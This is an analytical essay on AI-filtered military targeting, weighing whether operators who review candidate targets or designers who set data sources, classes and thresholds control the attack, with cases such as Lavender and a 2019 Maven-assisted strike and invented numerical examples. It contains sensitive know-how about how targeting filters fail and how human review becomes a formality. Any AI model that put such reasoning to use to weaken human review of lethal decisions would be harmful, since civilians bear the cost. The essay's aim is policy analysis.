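# Who Controls AI-Filtered Targeting: Operators Who Review Targets or Designers Who Set the Filter

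## Filtered targeting and the dispute over who controls it

Armed forces collect far more imagery, intercepted communications and other intelligence than their analysts can look at, and many now use artificial intelligence to sort it. Ukraine's deputy defence minister has said that AI goes through more than 50,000 video streams from the front line each month to find targets and put them on a map, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that US forces sift data with AI tools and said the tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The software passes a small share of this material to people as possible targets, and people decide what to strike.

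The sorting software is a filter. It scores what comes in and passes on only the people, objects and places it scores as possible targets, which are called candidates. The operator is whoever reviews candidates and approves or rejects them, such as an analyst, a targeting officer or a commander. The designer is whoever sets the filter's data sources, the classes of thing it detects, or the score at which it passes something on. People who study these systems disagree about whether the operator or the designer controls the attack that follows. The disagreement also matters in law, because international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what the parties may attack, places its duties on human beings.

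### From data to strike

A target's route runs through six steps: data collection, filter, list of candidates, operator review, command approval, strike.

The filter can only work with the data collected for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical inputs. Someone has to choose among these sources and connect them.

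The filter then scores each item. For drone video, this usually means a computer-vision model that detects and labels objects such as vehicles. Systems that score people use different data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli military database of individuals, as combining phone and messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. The people with the highest scores become candidates for lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A system's target profile is the pattern of data it takes to represent a target, such as the outline of a tank or a habit of moving house.

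The filter passes an item on when its score *s* is above a threshold *t*. It can make two kinds of error. A false candidate is an item that it passes on as a possible target although the item is not a lawful target. A miss is a real target that it fails to pass on. Lowering *t* tends to give fewer misses and more false candidates, and raising it does the reverse. A false candidate appears on the operator's screen, where someone may catch it, but a miss never appears there.

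Whether a candidate is false is a legal question and only partly a technical one. A filter can correctly identify an object as a truck and still produce a false candidate if the truck belongs to a farmer.

The operator receives a list, often ranked, of the potential targets that pass the filter. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that such software can describe (by flagging relevant information), predict (an enemy's movements, for example) or recommend (by nominating targets or a course of action), and that one system may do several of these. Wood and colleagues consider the step from describing to nominating serious because software that processes intelligence takes over some analytical work, while software that nominates targets can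 let people hand off the choice of who might die.

The operator is then supposed to check the candidate against other intelligence, and either rejects it or sends it to a commander with the authority to order an attack. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* gives the standard account of American practice, in which analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and commanders make the final decision. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, likewise gives commanders final approval over targeting and over how much risk is acceptable. An aircraft, missile battery or ground unit then carries out the strike.

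Real operations are messier than this. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases (setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result) and warn that the phases overlap and loop back. Militaries use force during execution, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three phases.

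A strike in Syria shows how filtered targeting works and why people disagree about who controls it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reconstructs the attack, which took place near the village of Barisha in October 2019, on the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting programme, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. On Shabibi's account, the filter made no technical error, because there was a vehicle there. If the men were civilians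 going home, the vehicle was still a false candidate, and the commander was in a position to find that out. But without the filter, the commander might never have considered that vehicle.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A targeting chain that includes human review uses a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a human decides on the attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention.

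Blanchard and Bruun use the distinction between general and particular decisions to explain how autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance on a type of target, and the machine applies that decision to a particular object. With a decision-support system, the user makes the particular decision. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant therefore attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a human believes the output and acts on it.

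The dispute about control is sharpest for decision-support systems because a person approves each target. Anyone who thinks control lies elsewhere has to explain why that approval gives the person less control than it appears to. With autonomous weapons, nobody claims that a human reviews each target, so the argument is mostly about whether armies should have such weapons and within what limits.

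The line between the categories isn't clean, either. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a human operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also warn of decision-support systems that armies use as *de facto* autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively approves whatever the system recommends. The formal description of such a system stays the same when it is used this way.

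Critics and defenders both tend to argue over these cases in terms of "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase in the longer form "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The phrase means that human control over each attack must be substantial and not a formality, but it deliberately leaves open how much control that takes.

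### The sufficiency claim and the relocation claim

Militaries that use filters generally defend them by claiming, in effect, that operator review of each candidate target is enough to keep control with the operator. Chatham House quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that humans would always make the "final decisions" about whether and when to shoot, and the Israeli military as calling its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

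The claim that operators control AI-filtered targeting requires only that a person with the authority to refuse looks at every candidate before an attack, and that a bad candidate does no harm unless that person accepts it. The filter need not be accurate or neutral. Supporters of the claim can add that commanders have always worked from information that somebody else selected, such as a scout's report.

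The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a more ambitious defence, that AI makes human judgment matter more. *The alibi of AI* (Downey, 2025) quotes their argument in order to disagree with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that narrow AI cannot handle command intentions, rules of engagement or moral leadership, so an army that relies more on AI will need its people more. They add that a human must specify what the machine should maximise or minimise. That seems right, but the human who specifies the goal may be a designer who finished work months before the operator's shift began. The operator's share of human judgment could therefore shrink even as human judgment becomes more important overall.

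That thought leads to the relocation claim, which holds that when operators see only filtered candidates, control passes to the designers. The argument is that an operator can approve or reject only the candidates that arrive, and the sources, classes and thresholds determine which ones do. Whoever chose those settings has therefore already made choices about whom to consider for attack, and the operator usually cannot revisit those choices or even see that anyone made them.

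A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, distinguishes a "triage trap" from ordinary automation bias, the more familiar worry that people trust computers too much. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one after giving the system's recommendation too much weight. In a triage trap, the commander sees only the target the system presents as best, because the system has already removed the competing hypotheses. More training in scepticism might help with automation bias, but it's harder to see how it would help with options the commander never learns about. The essay blames doctrine, command climate and institutions that prize tempo over deliberation, rather than engineers.

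People who make the relocation claim mean different things by it. On a strong reading, control has moved to the designers, and the operator's role is only a formality. On a weak reading, designers now share control with the operator.

Much of the careful literature supports the weak reading. Blanchard and Bruun observe that these systems can move some targeting decisions, including general choices about types of target, to the design and development stages, and that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. They still treat the user as making the particular decision. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes "distributed agency" spread across many places and networked systems. Outside the military, *Humans Outside the Loop* (2023) argues that people exert control over AI through data selection,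 design, training, testing and tuning. All of these claims are consistent with the operator still having control.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) comes closer to the strong reading. It argues that a system can keep a human nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the available options, the model's behaviour or the limits on its use. The paper is more about a state's control over its own weapons than an individual operator's control over an attack, but an argument with the same structure applies to the operator.

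The sufficiency claim is compatible with the weak reading if control means only the power to stop an attack, because an operator can have all of that power while designers shape the list. The two conflict if control also includes a say in what to consider, because an operator cannot get that say by reviewing the list.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a U.S. House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, that would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon system. It would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The sponsors evidently don't think a signature is enough, but their remedy is to strengthen the reviewer, so they still treat operator review as sufficient under certain conditions. A non-AI source can expose a wrongly listed target,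 but checking the list can't recover a target the filter left out. Two months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Control that nobody holds

Both claims take for granted that somebody controls the attack. It's possible that the operator loses control and nobody gains it.

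An engineer who sets a threshold does not know which people it will later catch, cannot see the street where they live, and cannot call off the aircraft. The threshold affects thousands of later decisions, but the engineer directs none of them. Meanwhile, an operator under pressure may be approving candidate targets with hardly a look. In that situation, many people influence the attack, but perhaps no one controls it.

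Downey takes a similar position, calling the human-in-the-loop safeguard a "convenient fallacy". In Downey's account, the operator and the programmer both end up as minor parts of a larger networked apparatus. Lawyers and ethicists call the related difficulty of tracing responsibility the "many hands problem". Blanchard and Bruun explain it through autonomous weapons, whose behaviour reflects decisions by many actors from early design to final use, and they expect similar difficulties with decision-support systems.

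Evidence that operators rubber-stamp targets is therefore not enough to establish the strong relocation claim. It would count against the sufficiency claim, but it would fit the third possibility just as well. Showing that control has moved to the designers requires evidence that they can foresee and direct, at least roughly, what the filter does in particular attacks.

### Who the designers are

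Quite different people can fill the role of designer. A data labeller who marks a blurred shape as a military truck helps to set a target profile. A vendor's engineers train the model and may decide when a new version replaces the old one. An officer may pick the threshold. Operators may also do some of the design work. Wood and colleagues report that, according to the American software company Palantir, users of its MetaConstellation platform can define their own rules for when it alerts them. A user who writes such a rule and then reviews the resulting alerts is both designer and operator.

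So who sets the filter is a factual question, and the answer can differ for each setting of a single system. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* distinguishes control over model versions, over escalation thresholds and limits on use, and over final approval, among other types of control. A supplier could hold one of these while the armed forces hold the rest.

If control moves from the operators who review targets to whoever sets the filter's threshold, the effect depends on who that is. When an officer sets it, control passes from one member of the armed forces to another and stays inside a chain of command with its own orders, records and discipline. A vendor's staff, by contrast, work outside that chain and may never learn which attacks their settings led to. Outsiders often can't tell whether an officer or a vendor sets the threshold because, as Wood and colleagues point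 out, militaries classify much of how their systems work or publish only parts of it.

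## How data sources, classes and thresholds decide what an operator sees

Some bad choices of data source, class or threshold show up on the operator's screen within the hour, but others leave the target list looking normal.

### Data sources

Someone decides which drones, satellites, phone networks and databases feed the filter, what area and period they cover, and which past examples engineers use to train it. The filter does not score anything outside that coverage. For example, a filter that ranks people by their phone use will never list a commander who sends every order by courier, however good the software is.

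The type of sensor also limits which differences between objects the filter can register. Article 36 illustrates this with landmines in a 2019 discussion paper on weapons that fire in response to sensor data. A mine with only a pressure plate can detect a target only by its weight, so one that goes off at 10 kg will go off under a soldier, a civilian or a cow. Targeting software uses data from richer sensors but has the same kind of limit. If an army truck and a farmer's truck look identical to a heat camera, they get the same score, and no threshold will separate them.

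The ICRC observes that training data can also lose their value quickly once fighting starts, because each side changes its tactics to surprise the other. It adds that when several decision-support systems feed into one planning process, an error in one can spread through the whole process. A database error appears in accounts of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

An operator can catch some of these problems. If a database lists a building as a barracks but this morning's video shows market stalls in the courtyard, a careful operator will question the entry. A missing source is much harder to notice. A list built from phone data alone looks like any other list, and the operator never sees the longer one that adding radio intercepts would have produced.

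### Classes

Someone also defines the classes, such as "military truck" or "rocket launcher", and labellers mark example images to train the software on what belongs in each. An item that fits no class is either left off the list or listed under the wrong label. If an enemy starts mounting rockets on civilian lorries and nobody has trained the filter on the new launcher, the filter will miss it or label it a lorry.

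Article 36 notes that a narrow target definition misses real targets whose sensor data don't quite match, while a crude one includes things nobody meant to attack. Its examples range from a system that recognises the sound of individual enemy ships to one that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general.

An operator will probably notice a class that is far too broad, because the list will fill up with tractors. But the name of a class can mislead. Article 36 warns against testing an engine-heat detector only on armoured vehicles and then telling the commander that it targets armoured vehicles. On an operator's screen, that label would seem to identify the object, although the software has detected only a hot engine. Wood and colleagues warn more generally that the way decision-support systems frame information can undermine careful judgment.

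Machine learning adds to the difficulty because features that no human would pick out may trigger a detection. This makes it hard to predict which harmless objects will also trigger one. An operator who looks at each object provides some protection against these false detections. The weapons Article 36 is writing about lack that protection because they fire without a human looking.

A class list can include things to protect as well as things to attack. The ICRC suggests that armies could build tools to track civilian populations or recognise the emblems that mark protected people and sites. Article 36 is wary of such classes in autonomous weapons because they shift the burden onto civilians to identify themselves, when the law presumes that people and things are civilian without evidence otherwise. If no warning appears beside a candidate target, the operator can't tell whether the software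 checked for an ambulance and found none, or has no class for ambulances.

### Thresholds

Whoever sets the threshold may be constrained by how many targets analysts can review. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, a study of companies that use an algorithm to shortlist job applicants, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) point out that a firm with a limited budget can interview only so many people and will set its cut-off to fit. A targeting cell with a fixed number of analysts has the same reason to choose a threshold that produces a list they can get through.

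Operators notice when a threshold is too low, because they spend the day rejecting false candidates. When it is too high, they get a short list of mostly good candidates, which looks to them like excellent software or a quiet sector. If operators complain about false candidates, somebody raises the threshold and the complaints stop. The system then misses more real targets, but operators don't complain about these because they don't know about them.

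### Counting false candidates and misses

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the filter and how much on the operator. Suppose an area holds *M* real targets and *C* civilian objects. The filter passes on a share *s* of the real targets (its detection rate) and a share *f* of the civilian objects (its false-alarm rate). The operator then approves a share *r* of the real targets on the list and a share *a* of the false candidates. This gives:

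- real targets approved = *M* · *s* · *r*
- civilian objects wrongly approved = *C* · *f* · *a*
- real targets the operator never sees = *M* · (1 − *s*)

In this invented example, an area holds 100 real targets and 9,900 civilian objects, and the operator approves 95% of the real targets that reach the list (*r* = 0.95). The table compares a strict threshold, a loose threshold, and the same loose threshold with a more careful operator.

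| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Loose threshold, more careful operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *s* | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False-alarm rate *f* | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Approval rate for false candidates *a* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Candidates on the list | 110 | 585 | 585 |
| Real targets approved | 57 | 86 | 86 |
| Civilian objects wrongly approved | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Real targets never seen | 40 | 10 | 10 |
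| Review time at 20 seconds each | 37 minutes | 3¼ hours | 3¼ hours |
| Review time at 10 minutes each | 18 hours | 98 hours | 98 hours |

Civilian objects outnumber real targets by 99 to 1 here, so even a low false-alarm rate puts many of them on the list. They make up 45% of the list under the strict threshold and 85% under the loose one. Loosening the threshold adds 30 real targets and about 446 civilian objects.

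The operator has great power over what happens to those false candidates. Under the loose threshold, the number of civilian objects wrongly approved can range from 0 to 495, depending entirely on *a*. Cutting *a* from 0.10 to 0.02 lowers that number from 50 to 10 without any change to the software. This strongly supports the sufficiency claim, at least where the main concern is civilian deaths.

But *r* and *a* don't appear in the formula for targets never seen. Under the strict threshold, an operator who approved every real target on the list and rejected every false candidate would still approve only 60 of the 100 real targets, because the filter left out the other 40. The number of unseen targets changes only if *s* changes, and *s* depends on the filter's settings.

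Operators may not have full control over *a*, because careful review takes time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays reports of officers approving a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. At that pace, one person can clear the loose list in an afternoon. At ten minutes per candidate, still a short time to compare a target with other intelligence, the same list takes one person twelve eight-hour shifts. If reducing *a* to 0.02 requires careful checking, the person who loosened the threshold has also decided how many analysts the army needs. If the army doesn't supply them, *a* will be higher, and it would be odd to attribute that to the operator alone.

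### Rejecting and proposing

An operator who works from a list can reject targets on it but can't propose others. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines the consequences of this kind of arrangement by comparing two organisations, each with two fallible managers who judge projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both managers approve it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, so a project that one manager rejects can still be approved by the other.

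If each manager approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂, a hierarchy accepts *p*₁² of the good projects and *p*₂² of the bad ones. A polyarchy accepts *p*₁(2 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(2 − *p*₂). With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the hierarchy accepts 81% of the good projects and 1% of the bad, and the polyarchy accepts 99% and 19%. A filter followed by an operator is a hierarchy because a target must pass both, so the formulas multiply *s* by *r* and *f* by *a*, and the operator can only shorten the filter's list.

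Sah and Stiglitz also say that a hierarchy is the better choice when bad projects are common relative to good ones and the harm from a bad project is large relative to the benefit of a good one. An army that cares about civilian lives and operates among many civilians is in that position. A designer who wanted to protect civilians might therefore well choose to prevent operators from adding targets. But this restriction can also endanger civilians. A launcher that the filter missed may fire on a town the next day, and a target that never reached the list may have been one that the army could attack with less danger to people nearby.

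Operators could get some power to propose targets by looking through what the filter discarded. Under the strict threshold in the example, that means about 9,890 items, of which 40 are real targets. Reviewing all of them at twenty seconds each would take 55 hours, which defeats the purpose of having a filter. A random sample of 500 would take under three hours and contain about two real targets. Finding two would show that the filter misses real targets, but it wouldn't be enough to estimate accurately how many.

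*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-assistance payments in the United States, shows why items that a filter discards are worth reviewing. In the simulation, AI flags suspected payment errors for staff to correct, but it cannot detect some kinds of error. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, compared with 27 when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The ordinary reviews helped because they could find errors that the AI could not detect.

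Sampling what the filter discarded can reveal a threshold that is too strict or a class that somebody forgot to include, but it can't reveal anyone missing from the data the filter read, such as a commander who communicates by courier. To find that person, an operator needs a source of information that doesn't pass through the filter and the authority to put a name forward based on it.

### When the operator repeats the filter's mistake

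So far *a* has been constant, which assumes that the operator has the same 10% chance of approving any false candidate. This assumption simplifies the calculation, but it is almost certainly wrong.

Suppose a filter lists a man because his phone has been in contact with a militant group, but he got the phone from a cousin last week. An operator who checks the call records will see the same suspicious pattern that the filter scored. This check can confirm that the filter processed the records correctly, but not that the man is the person in them, because the mistake is in the records themselves. Similarly, anyone who rechecked the video in which Project Maven's software picked out a vehicle near Barisha would also have seen a vehicle.

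Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed breast-cancer screening in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the software and the reader missed features independently, the chance that both miss a feature would be the product of their separate chances. In general, the chance is that product plus a covariance, which is positive when X-rays that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader. Strigini et al. warn against assuming that the covariance is zero.

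The formula carries over to false candidates. Give each civilian object its own chance *f* of passing the filter, and its own chance *a* of getting approval from an operator who sees it. Then:

civilian objects wrongly approved = *C* · (average *f* · average *a* + covariance of *f* and *a*)

In another invented example with the loose threshold, 990 of the 9,900 civilian objects are lookalikes, such as pick-up trucks with long pipes on the back. A lookalike has a 41% chance of passing the filter and a 55% chance of being mistaken for a target by an operator who sees it. For the other 8,910 objects, the chances are 1% and 5%. The averages across all 9,900 objects are still 5% and 10%. But about 406 lookalikes now reach the list, and the operator approves about 223 of them, plus about 4 of the ordinary objects. The total is about 228, compared with 50 under the simple formula.

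The simple formula still holds if *a* is the approval rate for the false candidates that reach the operator, which is 46% here. A rate measured on one set of objects may not apply to another. An army that tested this operator on a random sample of civilian objects would find an error rate of 10%, and would greatly underestimate how often the operator approves false candidates on the job.

In real face recognition data, *a* changes with the threshold. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) took pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms scored as similar, and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. Each volunteer saw nine such pairs and three genuine matches. The volunteers wrongly said "same person" 8.5% of the time for pairs that would pass only the looser thresholds, and 21%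 of the time for pairs that would pass even a strict one. This makes sense, because strangers with very high similarity scores usually do look alike.

The volunteers' error rates also differed almost twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own. So whoever picks the software partly determines how well the reviewer will do, but the software's accuracy figures wouldn't show this effect.

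A stricter filter makes each remaining false candidate harder to catch, but it can still reduce the total number of errors. Between the loosest and strictest bands in the experiment, the algorithms' false matches fell about a hundredfold while the reviewers' error rate rose about two and a half times, so far fewer errors would survive both. In the invented targeting example, doubling *a* under the strict threshold raises the number of wrongly approved civilian objects from 5 to 10, still well below 50. How far the experiment applies to targeting is uncertain. The photographs were high quality, and people have a natural talent for recognizing faces that they don't have for vehicles seen from above. The volunteers also saw none of the algorithm's output, whereas real operators usually see it.

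*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 416 people on tasks that AI models had also done. With the forms of assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy went up. An army that measured only overall accuracy would count such a result as an improvement and miss the drop in corrected errors.

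Human review can still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about checking AI-written software, argues that people and machines differ enough to be worth combining, though it acknowledges that even separate human teams tend to make the same mistakes because some problems are hard for everyone. For instance, small image changes that reliably fool classifiers measurably affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. A human operator may therefore protect well against this kind of manipulation but poorly against mistakes that people also make, such as misidentifying a pick-up truck with pipes on the back.

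The obvious remedy is to check each candidate against a different kind of evidence. For the man with the cousin's phone, that might be a recent photograph or a report from someone who knows him. The proposed American requirement that commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source takes this approach, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. If a human analyst wrote a report from the same phone records, it will repeat the filter's mistake.

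It's hard to tell from the outside whether an operator is following the machine or independently making the same mistake. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers. On difficult X-rays, their hypothetical reader misses 40% of cancers when the software marks them correctly and 90% when it doesn't. The reader might be relying on the software. Or the software might have no influence, and the "difficult" group might mix easier X-rays, which the reader and the software both get right, with very hard ones, which both get wrong. Training readers to rely less on the software could help in the first case but would not in the second.

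An army could try to measure how often its operators and the AI filter make mistakes on the same targets. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for hospitals, which would score doctors and AI models on the same cases to see how often both fail together. The paper says this works only where someone can establish the right answer, and that hospitals would need to repeat the audit whenever a vendor changes the model. Armies would find this harder, because they learn who was in a targeted truck much less often than hospitals learn whether a patient had cancer.

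### Choosing from a machine-made shortlist

A small body of theory deals with people who choose from a machine-made list. Its results show when a shortlist leads to better or worse choices, but not who controls those choices.

The central paper, *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023), models an algorithm that ranks *n* items, exactly one of which is the best, and shows its top *k* to a human. The human picks one of these and has no access to the rest. The algorithm and the human both rank with random errors. In the main version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−*φ* · *d*), where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and *φ* measures accuracy. A higher *φ* makes badly scrambled rankings rarer.

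Their main positive result is that if the human and the algorithm are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the algorithm's list has exactly two items, they find the best item more often together than either does alone. For three items and *φ* = 1 in the model, each has a 67% chance of finding it alone, and together they have a 69% chance. The gain is small, but it occurs even though the algorithm is no more accurate than the human and sometimes discards the best item.

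The proof pairs each combination of rankings in which the human corrects the algorithm's wrong first choice with exactly one in which the human replaces a right first choice with a wrong one. Swapping the best item with the item the algorithm put first turns one case into the other, so there are equally many of each. Under the theorem's conditions, each correction is at least as probable as the error it is paired with, and some are more probable, so the human and algorithm together are more likely to choose the best item than the algorithm alone.

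The result reverses if the human treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds random errors to it. Donahue and colleagues call this full anchoring. They prove that the combination then always does worse than the algorithm alone, regardless of the list's length or either party's accuracy, because the human adds mistakes but no new information. In the three-item case, the chance of finding the best item drops from 67% for the algorithm alone to 55% for the two together. Full anchoring is an extreme assumption, and in their simulations with weaker anchoring, the combination could still beat either party alone if the anchoring was fairly weak or the list was short.

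When the human and the algorithm differ in accuracy, a good human can gain from a somewhat worse algorithm, but a good algorithm gains from a worse human only if the human is almost as good. The model doesn't show that armies should drop analysts once targeting software outperforms them, because the human in the model has to pick something. An operator who reviews targets can reject the whole list, and the operator's value comes mostly from those rejections. The model also treats all wrong picks as equally bad, so choosing a worse route home counts the same as targeting a house with a family in it.

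A shortlist can also raise average accuracy while causing errors in particular cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that make people choose from a machine-made set of answers. Some people who would have found the right answer by themselves get it wrong because the machine left it out. The paper finds a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm in data from two studies with human participants. It offers a method for keeping the harm below a limit that the method's user chooses, but the method relies on an assumption that nobody can verify.

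Designers can adjust how much choice a filter leaves the operator. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), software scores the actions open to a person and offers only those that score close enough to the best one. A single number, *ε*, sets how close they must be. At *ε* = 1 the person can choose any action. At *ε* = 0, with almost no randomness in the scoring, only the top-scoring action remains, and the paper describes the human as having no agency. As its title suggests, narrowing the choice can improve results. So an operator could get better outcomes while having less control, and evidence that a filter improves targeting wouldn't show that the operator still controls it.

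Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, extend the model of Donahue and colleagues to algorithms whose preferences differ from the human's. They find that such an algorithm can help the human more than one that shares the human's preferences. In their example, a driver named Alice chooses among three routes and mistakes the second-best for the best one time in ten. An app that shared her preferences would show her the best two routes, and she would still make the mistake. An app that wrongly prefers the worst route to the second-best would show her the best and the worst, and she would always choose correctly.

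This depends on the app's mistakes doing little harm and on the app removing the option that would have tempted Alice. The model also measures success by what Alice wants. In targeting, the people on the list have the most at stake, and the model does not include them.

The hiring model of Parasurama and Ipeirotis is the closest match to a targeting filter. An algorithm scores applicants and passes on those above a threshold, and a manager then scores the shortlist and hires those above a second threshold. Each score is a noisy estimate of the applicant's true quality, and the two scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that, if the accuracy of both scores is held fixed, the average quality of the people hired falls as the scores become more correlated, over a range that starts at zero correlation and depends on how accurate each score is.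 An employer learns more from two estimates based on different information than from two versions of the same estimate. With data from nearly 800,000 job applications, they could test their predictions about the diversity of hires but not this one about quality, so only the proof supports it.

They also explain where a high correlation can come from. Companies often have no record of how well people did the job, so they train the screening algorithm on human decisions instead. If those decisions are the hiring manager's own evaluations, the algorithm learns to select candidates the manager tends to like. A targeting filter trained on analysts' past approvals would similarly learn their habitual mistakes along with their good judgments, and the false candidates it sent them would tend to be ones they were already inclined to approve. The designer who chose that training data would have raised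 *a* without changing the operator's job.

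## Tests of whether an operator's review is meaningful: Sharkey's levels and Article 36's elements

An operator may approve nine candidates out of ten because the filter is excellent, because the operator shares its blind spots, or because the operator has stopped checking carefully. The approval rate is the same in all three cases, so deciding whether the review amounts to control requires asking what the operator knew, how long they had and what else they could have done.

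Sharkey's scale of levels and Article 36's list of elements are two of the best-known attempts to define meaningful review by an operator. Both come from campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons, who wrote largely for the diplomats who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They were writing mostly about weapons that fire by themselves, and their tests don't always fit software that recommends targets.

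### Sharkey's five levels

Engineers have long graded automated machinery by how much of the work is left to the human. Noel Sharkey adapted this idea to weapons in *Staying in the loop* (2016). He classifies weapons by how a human supervises them rather than by whether they are autonomous or semi-autonomous, which should make it easier to see who is responsible for what. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short guide published under the name of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Sharkey judges each of five levels of human control. The table's last column adds what each level might look like in filtered targeting.

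| Level | What the human and the program do | Sharkey's verdict | In filtered targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | A commander studies a launcher that an analyst found, then orders a strike |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | An operator chooses from a filter's candidates |
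| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable | An operator approves or rejects a single nomination |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | The strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it within, say, 30 seconds |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable | Anything that matches the target profile comes under attack |

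The verdicts depend on psychology's distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning, which Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. People use automatic reasoning for routine tasks like riding a bicycle. They use deliberative reasoning for tasks like making a diplomatic decision, but it takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and a tired or hurried operator may never begin to deliberate.

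Sharkey identifies four habits of automatic reasoning that are dangerous in someone who approves targets. People who reason this way settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and feel certain of it. They invent stories about what others intend, for example by mistaking men loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles. They tend to accept suggestions, including a computer's, and then to notice whatever supports what they already believe. They also ignore evidence that isn't in front of them, which Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to someone who hasn't looked around and seen the wolf that is after his goats.

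This last habit matters a great deal for filtered targeting, because a filter removes things from view. If a filter discards one of four candidates, the remaining three will seem like the only ones, and the operator can't look for the fourth by panning a camera, as an operator watching the man with the rifle could.

At level 2, Sharkey wants the operator to assess whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and whether any of the suggested targets is permissible. An operator who has too little time or works in a distracting room could miss that a target is unlawful. Sharkey rejects level 3 because operators come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for contrary evidence, as Cummings found in an experiment with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it before a deadline, which undermines the law's presumption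 in favour of civilians. An example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

The guide ends with five conditions that Sharkey considers necessary for meaningful human control. The person in charge of an attack, whether commander or operator, must:

1. know fully, when starting a specific attack, what is in the area around the target and what is happening there;
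2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may do, both incidental and accidental;
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

### A list or a single nomination

On Sharkey's scale, an operator who chooses from a filter's list seems to be at level 2, and one who approves or rejects a single nomination at level 3. By rejecting level 3 outright, Sharkey also rejects the most common form of the sufficiency claim.

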